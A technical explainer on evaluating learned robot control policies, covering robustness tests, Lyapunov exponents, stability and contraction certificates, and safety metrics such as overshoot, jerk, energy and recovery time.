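In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI coding agents could write controllers as good as policies trained by reinforcement learning. The agents used three Claude models, had an hour per task and could not use neural networks. Some tasks, on a simulated hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid, required a controller to move the robot a set distance and earn at least 90 per cent of a trained policy's average return. The agents managed this on every robot, but only in one to three of nine sessions.

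The researchers then ran the successful controllers again with a torso 20 per cent heavier, friction 30 per cent lower, motors 20 per cent weaker or gravity 10 per cent stronger. The table shows how often some of these controllers stayed upright and moved forward in 16 episodes. SIMBICON, a hand-designed method published in 2007, moves the legs through a cycle of target poses and corrects for balance.

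| Controller | Return | Heavier torso | Lower friction | Weaker motors | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, linear rule tuned by search | 5,265 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker, rhythm generator | 4,679 | 100% | 81% | 0% | 88% |
| Walker, SIMBICON | 4,429 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| Walker, earlier tuned SIMBICON | 3,254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON | 6,315 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
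| Humanoid, SIMBICON written for robustness | 6,027 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The trained TD3 policy for the walker had a return of 4,701. The linear rule had a higher return but fell under every perturbation. The earlier SIMBICON controller reached only 69 per cent of TD3's return but never fell under any of the four perturbations. TD3 fell when the motors were weaker, so the agents had matched its return and reproduced one of its weaknesses.

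The humanoid results show that robustness doesn't have to reduce return, though the walker results could suggest that it does. When the task required both speed and robustness, two of nine sessions produced SIMBICON controllers that withstood all the perturbations, including a 75-newton push. Both earned a higher return than the trained SAC policy, which earned 5,579. Wei and colleagues conclude that robustness appeared only when the specification required it. However, they compared the agents' controllers with single trained policies, each from one seed, and ran all the tests in simulation.

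These tests measure each perturbation at only two points, zero and one fixed size. A controller that always falls with motors 20 per cent weaker might cope with 15 per cent or fail at 1 per cent, like Doyle's controller. The size also matters for the comparison with reinforcement learning. In a separate task with 100-newton pushes, the agents' best controller survived 67.5 per cent of the time, below the required 90 per cent. A SAC policy trained with random pushes, physical changes, noise and delay survived 95 per cent. The 75-newton and 100-newton tests used different controllers, so their results cannot be joined into a curve. Running each controller at 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 newtons would show where the trained policy starts to do better.

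## Testing whether small perturbations grow

A controller that always falls when its motors are 20 per cent weaker might also react badly to a change too small for any sensor to register. The slope of a robustness curve at zero perturbation measures this sensitivity only noisily. A more direct test is to start two runs of the same policy in almost the same state and measure how fast they separate. Because the runs differ only in their starting states, the closed loop alone determines whether the gap shrinks or grows. The test uses recorded states and doesn't need a reward.

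### Lyapunov exponents

Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two states after $t$ steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\|\delta_0\|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

for a starting difference in the direction that grows fastest. With $\lambda_1 = 0.05$, a tiny deviation grows by about 5 per cent per step and doubles every 14 steps. With $\lambda_1 = -0.05$ it halves every 14 steps.

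For the cart whose position follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t$, each step multiplies the gap by $a$, so the exponent is $\ln a$. This is −0.69 for $a = 0.5$, −0.010 for $a = 0.99$ and +0.010 for $a = 1.01$. The exponent thus distinguishes the three policies without added noise.

A system with $N$ state variables has $N$ exponents. As the system runs, a tiny ball of starting states around the original one stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, becoming an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis, and the sum of the exponents is the growth rate of the volume. Young and Pugeault use the largest exponent and the sum to distinguish three cases.

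| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Label | Nearby trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate, but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate without settling into such a region |

The signs of the exponents alone do not prove that the states stay within a limited region. Suppose one variable doubles at every step and another shrinks to a quarter of its value. The exponents, 0.69 and −1.39, have a negative sum, yet the first variable grows without limit. Doyle's controller with a motor 2 per cent too strong is a similar case. Before calling a system chaotic, an evaluator should check that the recorded states stay within limits.

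An exponent of zero means that the gap changes more slowly than exponentially. Two carts that coast without friction at slightly different speeds drift apart steadily, but their exponent is zero. A walking robot that ignores its position along the track cannot have a negative maximal exponent if that position is part of the state, because a robot that starts 1 millimetre further forward stays 1 millimetre ahead.

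### Estimating the exponents

Young and Pugeault used a method that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. With their settings, the procedure is as follows.

1. Freeze the policy, remove all randomness from the policy and the simulator, and draw a starting state.
2. Make one copy of the system for each state variable (18 for the two-legged walker), and change that variable by 0.0001 in its copy.
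3. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
4. Subtract the original's state from each copy's state to get the gaps. Make the gaps perpendicular by keeping the first, removing from the second the part that points along the first, and so on through the list.
5. Record the natural logarithm of each gap's length divided by 0.0001. Then rescale every gap to 0.0001 and restart the copies at those distances from the original.
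6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the run reaches 1,000 steps, add up the logarithms for each gap, and divide by 1,000.
7. Repeat the whole procedure from 20 starting states and average the results.

Without step 4, all the gaps would turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and the evaluator could not measure the other exponents. An evaluator who needs only the maximal exponent can follow a single copy and rescale its gap. It is sensible to test the code first on a system with known exponents, such as the cart with $a = 0.99$.

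The perturbation must be large enough not to disappear in rounding errors, but small enough to remain a small deviation. A simulator that stores numbers in 32 bits cannot represent differences much below 0.000001 at a position of 10 metres. Rescaling matters because a gap stops growing once it is as wide as the region in which the robot moves. If the true exponent is 0.2, a gap of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 46 steps. If it then stays near 1, the average exponent over 1,000 steps without rescaling would be 0.009, about twenty times too low.

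The exponent also depends on the starting state. As Wang, Herbert and Gao point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023), a system with an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. In a version of their example, each step multiplies the state by 1.1 but keeps it between −1 and 1. From exactly 0, the exponent is 0.095. From any other start, the state reaches one of the two limits and stays there, and nearby trajectories merge. Averaging over starting states would hide this difference, so an evaluator should also look at the value for each start.

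Contact with the ground can also inflate the exponent. Suppose two copies of a ball hit a hard floor at 2 metres per second and rebound at the same speed, but one bounces slightly before the other. Between the two bounces, their velocities differ by 4 metres per second. If the program measures the gap then, it records growth by a factor of 40,000, which adds 0.011 to an exponent averaged over 1,000 steps. The gap would have shrunk again when the second ball bounced, but the program has already rescaled it. Such coincidences are rare, and many simulators soften contacts, but a legged robot touches the ground many times per episode. An evaluator can repeat the estimate with other perturbation sizes and rescaling intervals, and distrust any exponent that changes much.

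Episodes are also finite, but the exponent is defined over an infinite run. If a gap grows twentyfold early in an episode and then stays constant, the estimate over 1,000 steps is $\ln 20/1{,}000 = 0.003$, although the true exponent is zero. Young and Pugeault found that their estimates settled after 100 rescalings and 20 starting states, which suggests that 1,000 steps were enough for their tasks.

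Another option is to make the finite period part of the definition. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, use the finite-time Lyapunov exponent

$$\sigma(s_0, T) = \frac{1}{T}\ln \|J(s_0)\|$$

where $J(s_0)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the state after $T$ steps with respect to the starting state $s_0$, and $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which it stretches any small deviation. If $\sigma$ is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ throughout a convex region, then any two starts in that region satisfy

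$$\|\delta_T\| \le e^{\sigma_{\max} T}\,\|\delta_0\|$$

For example, with $\sigma_{\max} = 0.05$ and $T = 100$, the gap grows at most 148-fold, so two runs must start within about 0.0007 of each other to guarantee that they end within 0.1. The proof requires the state after $T$ steps to change smoothly with the starting state. This condition fails where a policy switches between a few fixed actions. A grid of sampled states may also miss the largest value in the region.

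### Seven simulated tasks

Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated exponents for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with three training seeds for each algorithm and task. For comparison, they included a controller that took no action. Its maximal exponent was about zero on every task, so the policies affected whether small changes grew. But a walker that takes no action soon lies on the floor, so this result doesn't show how much amplification is unavoidable in walking.

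The three simple tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole Balance), and swinging the pole up before balancing it. On all three, the maximal exponent was negative for SAC and TD3 and slightly positive for Dreamer V3, whose sum of exponents was negative. The four harder tasks were making a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a simulated cheetah run. On these, all three algorithms produced positive maximal exponents and negative sums.

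The study also treated the reward at each step as a trajectory and measured how fast two reward sequences separated. On the simple tasks, this reward exponent was negative for all three algorithms, even Dreamer V3, whose states separated. On the harder tasks, it was positive.

Young and Pugeault ran a SAC policy on Walker Walk and turned the torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction at the start. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably. They then varied the size of one starting perturbation, keeping its direction fixed, and plotted the total reward against it. The reward rose and fell sharply between neighbouring sizes and was sometimes very low, even though the policy performed well on average.

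These jumps cannot be the result of running too few episodes, because the policy and the simulator were deterministic and repeating a run would give the same total. A tolerance read from this plot would mean little, because a slightly larger perturbation often does less harm. An evaluator would have to average over many starting states to get a usable curve.

To reduce the exponents, Young and Pugeault used Dreamer V3's learned model to predict three continuations from the same state and added the variance between them to the policy's training loss. This penalises behaviour that makes the predictions spread out. They then tested the policies with Gaussian noise in every observation, with standard deviations from 0 to 1. The noise tests did not include the point mass.

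| Task | Return, before | Return, after | Exponent, before | Exponent, after | Return under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.033 | −0.028 | – |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.025 | 0.023 | Better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.015 | 0.024 | Better |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.169 | 0.065 | About the same |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.161 | 0.141 | Better |
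| Walker Run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.135 | 0.111 | Better |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.034 | 0.028 | About the same |

The exponent fell on six tasks, though only the point mass became stable. Changes in the exponent did not predict which policies would perform better under noise. Walker Stand had the largest fall, but its return under noise stayed about the same. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose, yet the return under noise improved.

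The fall in the exponent on Walker Stand may have made so little difference because small gaps still grow quickly. At a rate of 0.169, a gap of 0.0001 reaches 1 in about 55 steps. At 0.065 it takes about 141 steps, still a small part of a 1,000-step episode. Observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is also far larger than the deviations the exponent describes. Training did keep the walker's recorded trajectories closer together under such noise, but the reward for standing did not reflect this.

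### Equal returns before and after fine-tuning

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) provides a clearer case of matched returns. GIFT, short for "global stabilisation via intrinsic fine tuning", is a method for making an existing policy more stable. It starts from the observation that task rewards usually leave parts of the state unconstrained. For example, the reward for humanoid walking depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso but not on the position of each limb.

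GIFT first runs the trained policy from 128 starting states and keeps the sequence of observations with the highest total reward as a reference. It then continues training with a different reward. At each step it finds the reference observation closest to the robot's current one and takes the next observation in the reference as the target. If the robot's next observation is a distance $d$ from this target, the reward is

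$$\hat r = \frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2 + 1}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{17/3} \approx 2.38$$

The reward is 1 at the target and 0.5 at a distance of 0.42. The original task reward plays no further part in training.

Young and Pugeault applied GIFT to SAC and PPO policies for the two-legged walker and a humanoid, with three seeds each. They measured returns and exponents from 100 starting states.

| Policy and task | Return, before | Return, after | Exponent, before | Exponent, after |
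|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Walker Walk | 975.7 | 974.4 | 0.0661 | 0.0047 |
| SAC, Humanoid Walk | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
| PPO, Walker Walk | 960.5 | 903.8 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| PPO, Walker Run | 656.2 | 634.9 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| PPO, Humanoid Stand | 83.5 | 13.3 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |

SAC's two returns on Walker Walk differ by 1.3 points, about as much as the uncertainty in either. The exponents differ by a factor of 14, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals are far apart.

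To turn the exponents into times, we need their unit, which *GIFT* doesn't state. The 2024 definition counts time in steps, and the results fit that reading. At 0.1918 per step, a gap of 0.0001 on Humanoid Walk reaches 1 in about 48 steps, and the plots for this task show SAC trajectories that start 0.0001 apart and end far apart. If the unit were seconds, the same growth would take 48 seconds, which is longer than the 25-second episode.

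A deviation therefore grows a thousandfold in $\ln 1{,}000 / \lambda_1$ steps. On Walker Walk this takes about 105 steps for the original SAC policy and about 1,470 for the fine-tuned one, which is longer than the 1,000-step episode. Under the fine-tuned policy, a deviation grows about 110-fold over a whole episode, so a starting difference of 0.0001 reaches roughly 0.01.

PPO's exponent never fell by more than a factor of about three, whereas SAC's fell by about an order of magnitude. The paper, however, describes the reduction as about an order of magnitude for both algorithms. On Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose slightly, although the intervals overlap, and its average return fell.

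PPO on the humanoid also shows that a low exponent alone doesn't make a policy good. Before fine-tuning, its exponent for standing was 0.0116, less than a fifth of SAC's 0.0654, but its return was 83.5 out of 1,000. After fine-tuning, the exponent was lower still and the return fell to 13.3. A humanoid that has fallen over and barely moves would give results like these. Exponents are therefore useful mainly for comparing policies that already do the task.

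The SAC humanoids' returns rose by about 9 per cent on average after fine-tuning. Most of this gain came from Humanoid Run, where the uncertainty in the new return was 93.5 points. Young and Pugeault attribute the gain to fewer falls, but the policies were also trained further towards the best run found, which might have helped regardless of the exponent. The returns in *GIFT* come from tests without added sensor noise, so it remains unclear how well the more stable policies tolerate it.

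### When return becomes fractal

The jagged plot for Walker Walk can be explained mathematically by comparing how fast trajectories separate with how fast discounting reduces the weight of later rewards, as Wang and colleagues did.

Suppose two starts differ by a small distance $\delta$ and the gap grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the maximal exponent. If the reward changes at most in proportion to the state, the difference in discounted reward at step $t$ is at most a constant times

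$$\gamma^t \delta e^{\lambda t} = \delta\, e^{(\lambda + \ln\gamma)t}$$

If $\lambda < -\ln\gamma$, these terms shrink and their sum is proportional to $\delta$. Halving the starting difference then halves the upper bound on the change in return.

If $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$, the terms grow until the gap is as wide as the set of possible states. This happens after about $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. From then on, the two runs may have completely different rewards, and only the discount limits the difference. The remaining terms add up to at most a constant times

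$$\gamma^{T} = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

When the Hölder exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, the return can change very steeply over tiny distances, and its plot can be fractal, with new peaks and dips at every magnification.

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold $-\ln\gamma$ is 0.01005. SAC's exponent on Walker Walk was well above this threshold before fine-tuning with GIFT and below it afterwards. For the original policy, $\alpha$ is about 0.15, so making the bound on the change in return ten times smaller would require a starting difference nearly four million times smaller.

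Wang and colleagues prove the same result for small changes to a policy's weights. This matters for training because methods such as PPO follow the slope of the return, and a fractal function may have no slope.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible states is closed and bounded, the episode never ends, and the policy is deterministic. It also assumes that the next state, the reward and the action change at most in proportion to changes in their inputs. The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but it does not prove that the return is rough. For example, a constant reward gives a perfectly smooth return even if the motion is chaotic. Wang and colleagues give an example that reaches the limit, so no better general guarantee is possible under these assumptions.

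With a finite episode and differentiable dynamics, the return is always smooth in the strict sense, but its slope can be so steep that no practical test would detect the smoothness. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) bounds this slope, and the bound grows exponentially with episode length. The plot for the walker covered 1,000 steps, so its jaggedness is consistent with both results.

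Wang and colleagues also tested randomly initialised policies on standard tasks. They varied the weights by different amounts and measured how quickly the variance of the return shrank as the changes became smaller. For a smooth function, the variance is proportional to the square of the size of the change. The inverted pendulum came very close, with a power of 1.98. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion, had an estimated Hölder exponent of 0.43. The policies were untrained, so these results concern the start of training. An evaluator can apply the same method to a trained policy by varying its starting state instead of its weights.

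### Whether chaos matters for safety

A walking robot doesn't need to repeat the same trajectory to be safe, just as a person can safely cross a room twice without placing their feet in exactly the same spots. The robot's safety requirements usually set limits, such as a maximum lean or a minimum distance from people, and many different trajectories can stay within them.

Long-run behaviour can be regular even when single runs are unpredictable. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, $s_{t+1} = m s_t(1 - s_t)$. For $m = 4$, the Lyapunov exponent is 0.69, and two runs that start 0.0001 apart differ completely after about 13 steps. Yet almost every run spends about 20 per cent of its time above 0.9. If 0.9 were a safety limit, an evaluator could reliably estimate how often it is violated without being able to predict individual violations.

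Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove a related result for returns. They assume that the system includes some randomness, that nearby states lead to similar probabilities for the next state, and that discounting outweighs any remaining growth. The whole distribution of returns then changes smoothly with the starting state, and so does the average return. A robustness curve averaged over noisy episodes can therefore be smooth even though each episode is chaotic. The proof doesn't cover chaotic systems that are fully deterministic and fully observed, and they warn that it may fail near a point where a small change in conditions switches the system to a different kind of motion.

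Rapid separation can even mean that a policy is avoiding an obstacle. Two robots approaching a pillar from almost the same position may pass it on opposite sides. Nasir and Zenati therefore interpret high finite-time exponents around an obstacle as a barrier learned by the policy, and use their average along the obstacle's edge as a safety score. But the exponent would also be high if one robot passed the pillar and the other hit it and stopped, so the evaluator has to count collisions to distinguish the two cases.

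Convergence can also be harmful. A policy that always gets stuck in the same corner has a negative exponent there. To find such traps, Nasir and Zenati start many runs at random and map where they finish. They then restart from each unintended place where runs collect and record how many reach the goal.

A positive exponent matters when someone has to predict the motion. Suppose a monitor stops a humanoid whenever it predicts a collision within the next second (40 steps). At SAC's original exponent on Humanoid Walk, an error in the estimated state grows about 2,100-fold in that time, so a 1-millimetre error could become 2 metres. After fine-tuning, the same error grows by only 15 per cent. Chaos also makes an accident harder to investigate, because replaying a log with slightly rounded values may not reproduce it.

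Divergence is more serious if some trajectories lead to a fall. *GIFT* shows one Humanoid Walk episode in which the original SAC policy fell, while the fine-tuned policy stayed upright from the same start. A chaotic policy may visit a wide range of states, and a few of them may be impossible to recover from, but the policy's exponent doesn't show whether such states exist.

The weight given to the exponent should therefore depend on what the robot is required to do. If it has to follow a set path, as in docking or surgery, small deviations must die out. If it only has to stay within limits, an evaluator can start many runs from states that all lie within the sensor's error of one state, and plot the largest lean or the closest approach in each run. If those values stay well inside the limits, a positive exponent mainly means that the robot is harder to predict. Values that spread towards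 the limits are direct evidence of danger, whatever the exponent is.

### What stability certificates prove

A Lyapunov exponent is estimated only from the runs tested. Control engineers prefer proofs that cover every starting state in a region, and recent research has tried to extend such proofs to learned policies.

The oldest kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, $V$, which resembles the energy of a system with friction. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step:

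$$V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t)$$

If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable. For the cart with $a = 0.99$, $V = x^2$ works, because it falls by about 2 per cent each step.

Finding a suitable $V$ for a neural network policy is difficult. For example, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum back and forth before lifting it upright, so simple measures of progress rise and fall. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) requires only that a weighted average of $V$ over the next $M$ steps be lower than its current value. Its $V$ combines the policy's own estimate of future reward with a correction that a second network learns.

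One of their examples also shows that maximising discounted return does not guarantee stability. The system is $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$ with a cost of $x_t^2 + u_t^2$ per step. The optimal policy stabilises it only if the discount factor is above 1/3. With heavier discounting, stabilising $x$ would add more to the discounted cost than it removes, so the best policy lets $x$ grow. An earlier method based on ordinary Lyapunov functions could prove stability only for discount factors above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowered this threshold to 0.62, and longer averages brought it closer to 1/3, so a failed proof is weak evidence that a policy is unstable.

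Long and colleagues checked the condition for trained policies at 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum and a million sampled states of a cart-pole, and it held at all of them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a small region of failure could lie between the samples. The check also left out a small ball around the target, since learned policies often settle near the target instead of exactly on it.

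Full proofs came from training new controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and using a program that bounds a network's output over whole regions. These proofs certify part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. Averaging over three steps instead of one increased the certified volume from 42.9 to 89.6 for the pendulum, but only from 103.3 to 113.5 for a flying robot with six state variables.

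A region of attraction guarantees where the system ends up, but not that it avoids a wall on the way. An ordinary Lyapunov function gives some protection, because a system that starts inside a certified region defined by a fixed upper limit on $V$ never leaves it. The averaged version does not guarantee this, because $V$ may rise temporarily. An evaluator with a safety limit near the edge of the region needs to know which version the certificate uses.

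Lyapunov functions of this kind concern convergence to one target state, which suits a balancing pole but not a vehicle that must follow a path. Contraction is the corresponding property for moving systems. It means that any two trajectories approach each other at a set rate or faster:

$$\|\delta(t)\| \le C\,\|\delta(0)\|\,e^{-\lambda_c t}$$

Here $\lambda_c$ is positive when the gap shrinks, the opposite of the convention for Lyapunov exponents. The constant $C$ allows the gap to widen at first. With $C = 5$, a deviation of 10 centimetres could briefly become 50, so two certificates with the same rate but different values of $C$ can have very different consequences for safety.

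In *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) train a network to produce a distance measure under which the gap between trajectories should shrink, and they reward a PPO policy for reducing that distance to a reference path. They prove that if a contracting policy exists, the policy with the highest discounted return brings the error to zero for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

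The proof of exponential convergence has a stricter condition. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, it requires a policy that roughly halves a bounded version of the tracking cost at every step. Few real machines correct their errors that fast. Both proofs apply to the optimal policy, which PPO may not find.

Cho and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that accounts for errors in the robot model. They measure the largest error on a set of separate test runs and use it to bound the long-run average tracking error with a chosen probability. The bound holds only if the new run resembles the test runs. They also tried the policies on a wheeled robot, a flapping drone and a six-legged robot.

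| Method | What it establishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal Lyapunov exponent | Average growth rate of tiny deviations in the tested runs | Larger deviations and untested starts |
| Finite-time exponent, bounded over a region | Largest growth of a deviation over a fixed number of steps | What happens after the last step |
| Lyapunov function | Convergence to one target state | Tasks without a fixed target |
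| Certified region of attraction | Convergence from every start in the region | Limits crossed on the way |
| Contraction | Convergence of any two trajectories at a set rate | The initial widening, unless $C$ is small |

All the proofs depend on a model of the machine, so a certificate may no longer apply if the real motor is stronger than the model assumes, just as Doyle's optimal controller lost its stability. The proofs are also hard to extend to larger systems. Long and colleagues have not yet applied their method to humanoids or dexterous robot hands, and formally checking a neural network policy together with its learned certificate is still very slow. For a humanoid like the one in *GIFT*, an evaluator currently has to rely on measured exponents and tests with larger perturbations.

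## Choosing metrics besides return

A robustness curve can show any metric calculated from a recording, so the evaluator has to decide which ones are worth including. Simulators log joint angles, speeds and motor commands at every step, which makes metrics such as path length and energy easy to compute. But the most important harm may involve a quantity that nobody logs, such as how hard an arm presses against a person.

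### Starting from what can go wrong

It is better to start by listing the ways the machine could cause harm or fail, for example when a wheeled robot with an arm carries a mug of hot coffee to someone at a table. For each one, the evaluator identifies the physical quantity that would change and chooses a metric for it.

| What could go wrong | Metric | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm presses against the person | Largest contact force | Newtons |
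| The coffee spills | Largest horizontal acceleration of the mug | Metres per second squared |
| The robot knocks other things over | Distance that other objects move | Metres |
| Someone bumps the robot and it stays off course | Recovery time | Seconds |
| The gearbox wears out | Frequency of the motor commands | Hertz |
| The battery runs out on the way | Energy per metre travelled | Joules per metre |

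This method often supplies a limit as well. When a mug accelerates steadily at $a$, the surface of the coffee tilts to a slope of $a/g$, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the mug has a radius of 4 centimetres and the coffee stands 2 centimetres below the rim, the coffee reaches the rim at a slope of 2/4, which corresponds to an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. Sloshing could cause a spill at a lower acceleration, so the limit should be lower than this. The metric has to be the largest acceleration, because a single jolt can spill the coffee even when the average over the journey is low.

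If the logs lack a quantity on the list, the evaluator needs to add a sensor or change the simulator. Substituting a quantity already in the logs would leave the corresponding hazard untested.

### Success, stages and violations

Stage completion extends the success rate to each part of the task. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, use four stages for robot arms: grasp, lift, transport and place. For $N$ episodes, the rate for one stage is

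$$M_{\text{stage}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{episode } e \text{ completed the stage}\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Stage rates can separate two policies with the same success rate when one drops objects and the other carries them to the wrong place, as in Kress-Gazit and colleagues' comparison.

An evaluator should check stage rates against the success rate before using them. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, Mai and colleagues' Cosmos policy succeeded in 98.0 per cent of episodes but completed the place stage in only 41.8 per cent. Its transport rate was also higher than its grasp rate. The stage rates cover only episodes with decoded object positions, and some LIBERO tasks, such as opening a drawer, involve no placing. Even with these caveats, an evaluator cannot use the stage rates to identify where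 the policy fails.

Mai and colleagues also measure how far a policy moves objects that it should leave alone. If $D$ is the set of these objects and $p_t^i$ is the position of object $i$ at step $t$, the average displacement is

$$M_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left\|p_T^i - p_0^i\right\|$$

in metres. The average was 0.011 for Cosmos and 0.211 for π0.5, although their success rates were close, at 98.0 and 96.6 per cent. An object that the arm pushes away and later pushes back has no final displacement, so they also add up the distance it travels along the way.

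Constraint cost counts safety violations separately from reward:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the system breaks a limit at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The metric is in steps, or in seconds if multiplied by the step length. It detects a cart that completes its task but leaves its permitted zone. It does not measure severity. A cart that goes 1 centimetre too far for 50 steps scores 50, while one that goes 50 centimetres too far for one step scores 1. Recording the largest excess in metres adds a measure of severity.

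### Tracking, overshoot and settling

Tracking error measures how far a system strays from a reference path $x^{\text{ref}}$. The usual summary is the root-mean-square error:

$$e_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|x_t - x_t^{\text{ref}}\right\|^2}$$

Tracking error is measured in metres for position and metres per second for speed. It shows when a robot reaches its destination but cuts corners. The formula compares the robot's actual and intended positions at the same moment, so a robot that follows the path exactly but runs 0.2 seconds late at 1 metre per second has an error of 20 centimetres. That delay matters if the robot has to meet a moving conveyor belt. If the hazard is a wall beside the path, the distance to the nearest point on the path is a better measure.

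A fixed scale can also hide errors in slow movements. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, tested a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on a series of speed commands. They scaled its errors by the commanded speed as well as the maximum speed, so that errors at low speeds still counted.

Overshoot and settling time describe the response to a sudden command to move from $x_0$ to $x^*$. For a movement in the positive direction,

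$$\text{overshoot} = 100\,\frac{\max_t x_t - x^*}{x^* - x_0}$$

in per cent, with a value of zero if the system never passes the target. A gripper that has to move 40 centimetres and stop 5 centimetres short of a glass will hit it if the overshoot reaches 12.5 per cent.

Settling time is the time in seconds until the error falls within a small band, often 2 per cent of the movement, and stays there:

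$$t_s = \min\left\{t : |x_{t'} - x^*| \le 0.02\,|x^* - x_0| \text{ for all } t' \ge t\right\}$$

Measuring an arm's motion after it first reaches its target shows whether the arm keeps vibrating and blurs its camera's pictures, even if it arrived quickly. Many simulators end a successful episode as soon as the arm gets there, so the recording must continue past that point.

### Smoothness and energy

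Kobayashi and Yamanaka measure smoothness by the average squared change in action from one step to the next:

$$M_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left\|a_t - a_{t-1}\right\|^2$$

The mean squared change between consecutive actions is measured in the square of the action's unit, such as newtons squared. It would be high for a cart that jumps from side to side around a position it could hold. The metric is directly comparable only between policies with the same control rate. If a controller follows the same smooth curve of force over time but updates the force twice as often, each change is half as large and the metric falls to about a quarter.

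Action change also mixes large slow movements with small fast ones. At 100 commands per second, a force that swings by 1 newton once a second changes about as much per step as one that swings by 0.1 newtons ten times a second. If the arm naturally vibrates at 10 hertz, the small fast force is the one that will shake it. A spectral metric separates them by breaking the command sequence into frequencies $f_i$ with amplitudes $A_i$ and calculating the average frequency:

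$$\bar f = \frac{\sum_i A_i f_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Kobayashi and Yamanaka compared the frequencies, in hertz, of three policies for a simulated 15-segment swimmer. All three had returns of around 200, but the policy without a smoothing method generally used higher frequencies.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, calculate it from the gripper's position $x_t$ and the time step $\Delta t$. If $\alpha_t = (x_{t+2} - 2x_{t+1} + x_t)/\Delta t^2$ is the estimated acceleration, the average jerk is

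$$\text{jerk} = \mathrm{mean}_t\,\frac{\left\|\alpha_{t+1} - \alpha_t\right\|}{\Delta t}$$

Jerk, measured in metres per second cubed, is high when the arm starts or stops abruptly. Calculating it from position readings involves dividing by $\Delta t$ three times, which magnifies sensor noise. At 20 readings per second, one reading that is wrong by 1 millimetre creates a false jerk of up to 24 metres per second cubed, even if the arm is still.

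Energy, in joules, can be estimated from the torque $\tau$ and angular velocity $\omega$ of each joint $j$:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j}\left|\tau_{j,t}\,\omega_{j,t}\right|\Delta t$$

This metric identifies a walker that moves its legs far more than its speed requires. But a robot standing still with bent knees does no mechanical work by this formula, although its motors draw current and heat up. An evaluator concerned about draining the battery or overheating a motor should measure electrical power or temperature instead.

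### Recovery and safety margins

Recovery time is how long the system takes to return to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its reference after a disturbance at time $t_0$ and stay there:

$$t_{\text{rec}} = \min\left\{\tau \ge 0 : \|x_t - x_t^{\text{ref}}\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } t \ge t_0 + \tau\right\}$$

Recovery time, measured in seconds, shows when a policy survives a push but then wanders for a long time. The results must include episodes in which the robot never recovers. Suppose two robots each recover from eight light pushes, taking 1 second each time. After each of two hard pushes, one robot falls and the other recovers in 3 seconds. Averaged over successful recoveries only, the robot that fell scores 1 second and the better one 1.4. The percentage of pushes followed by recovery within 3 seconds ranks the robots correctly, at 80 and 100 per cent.

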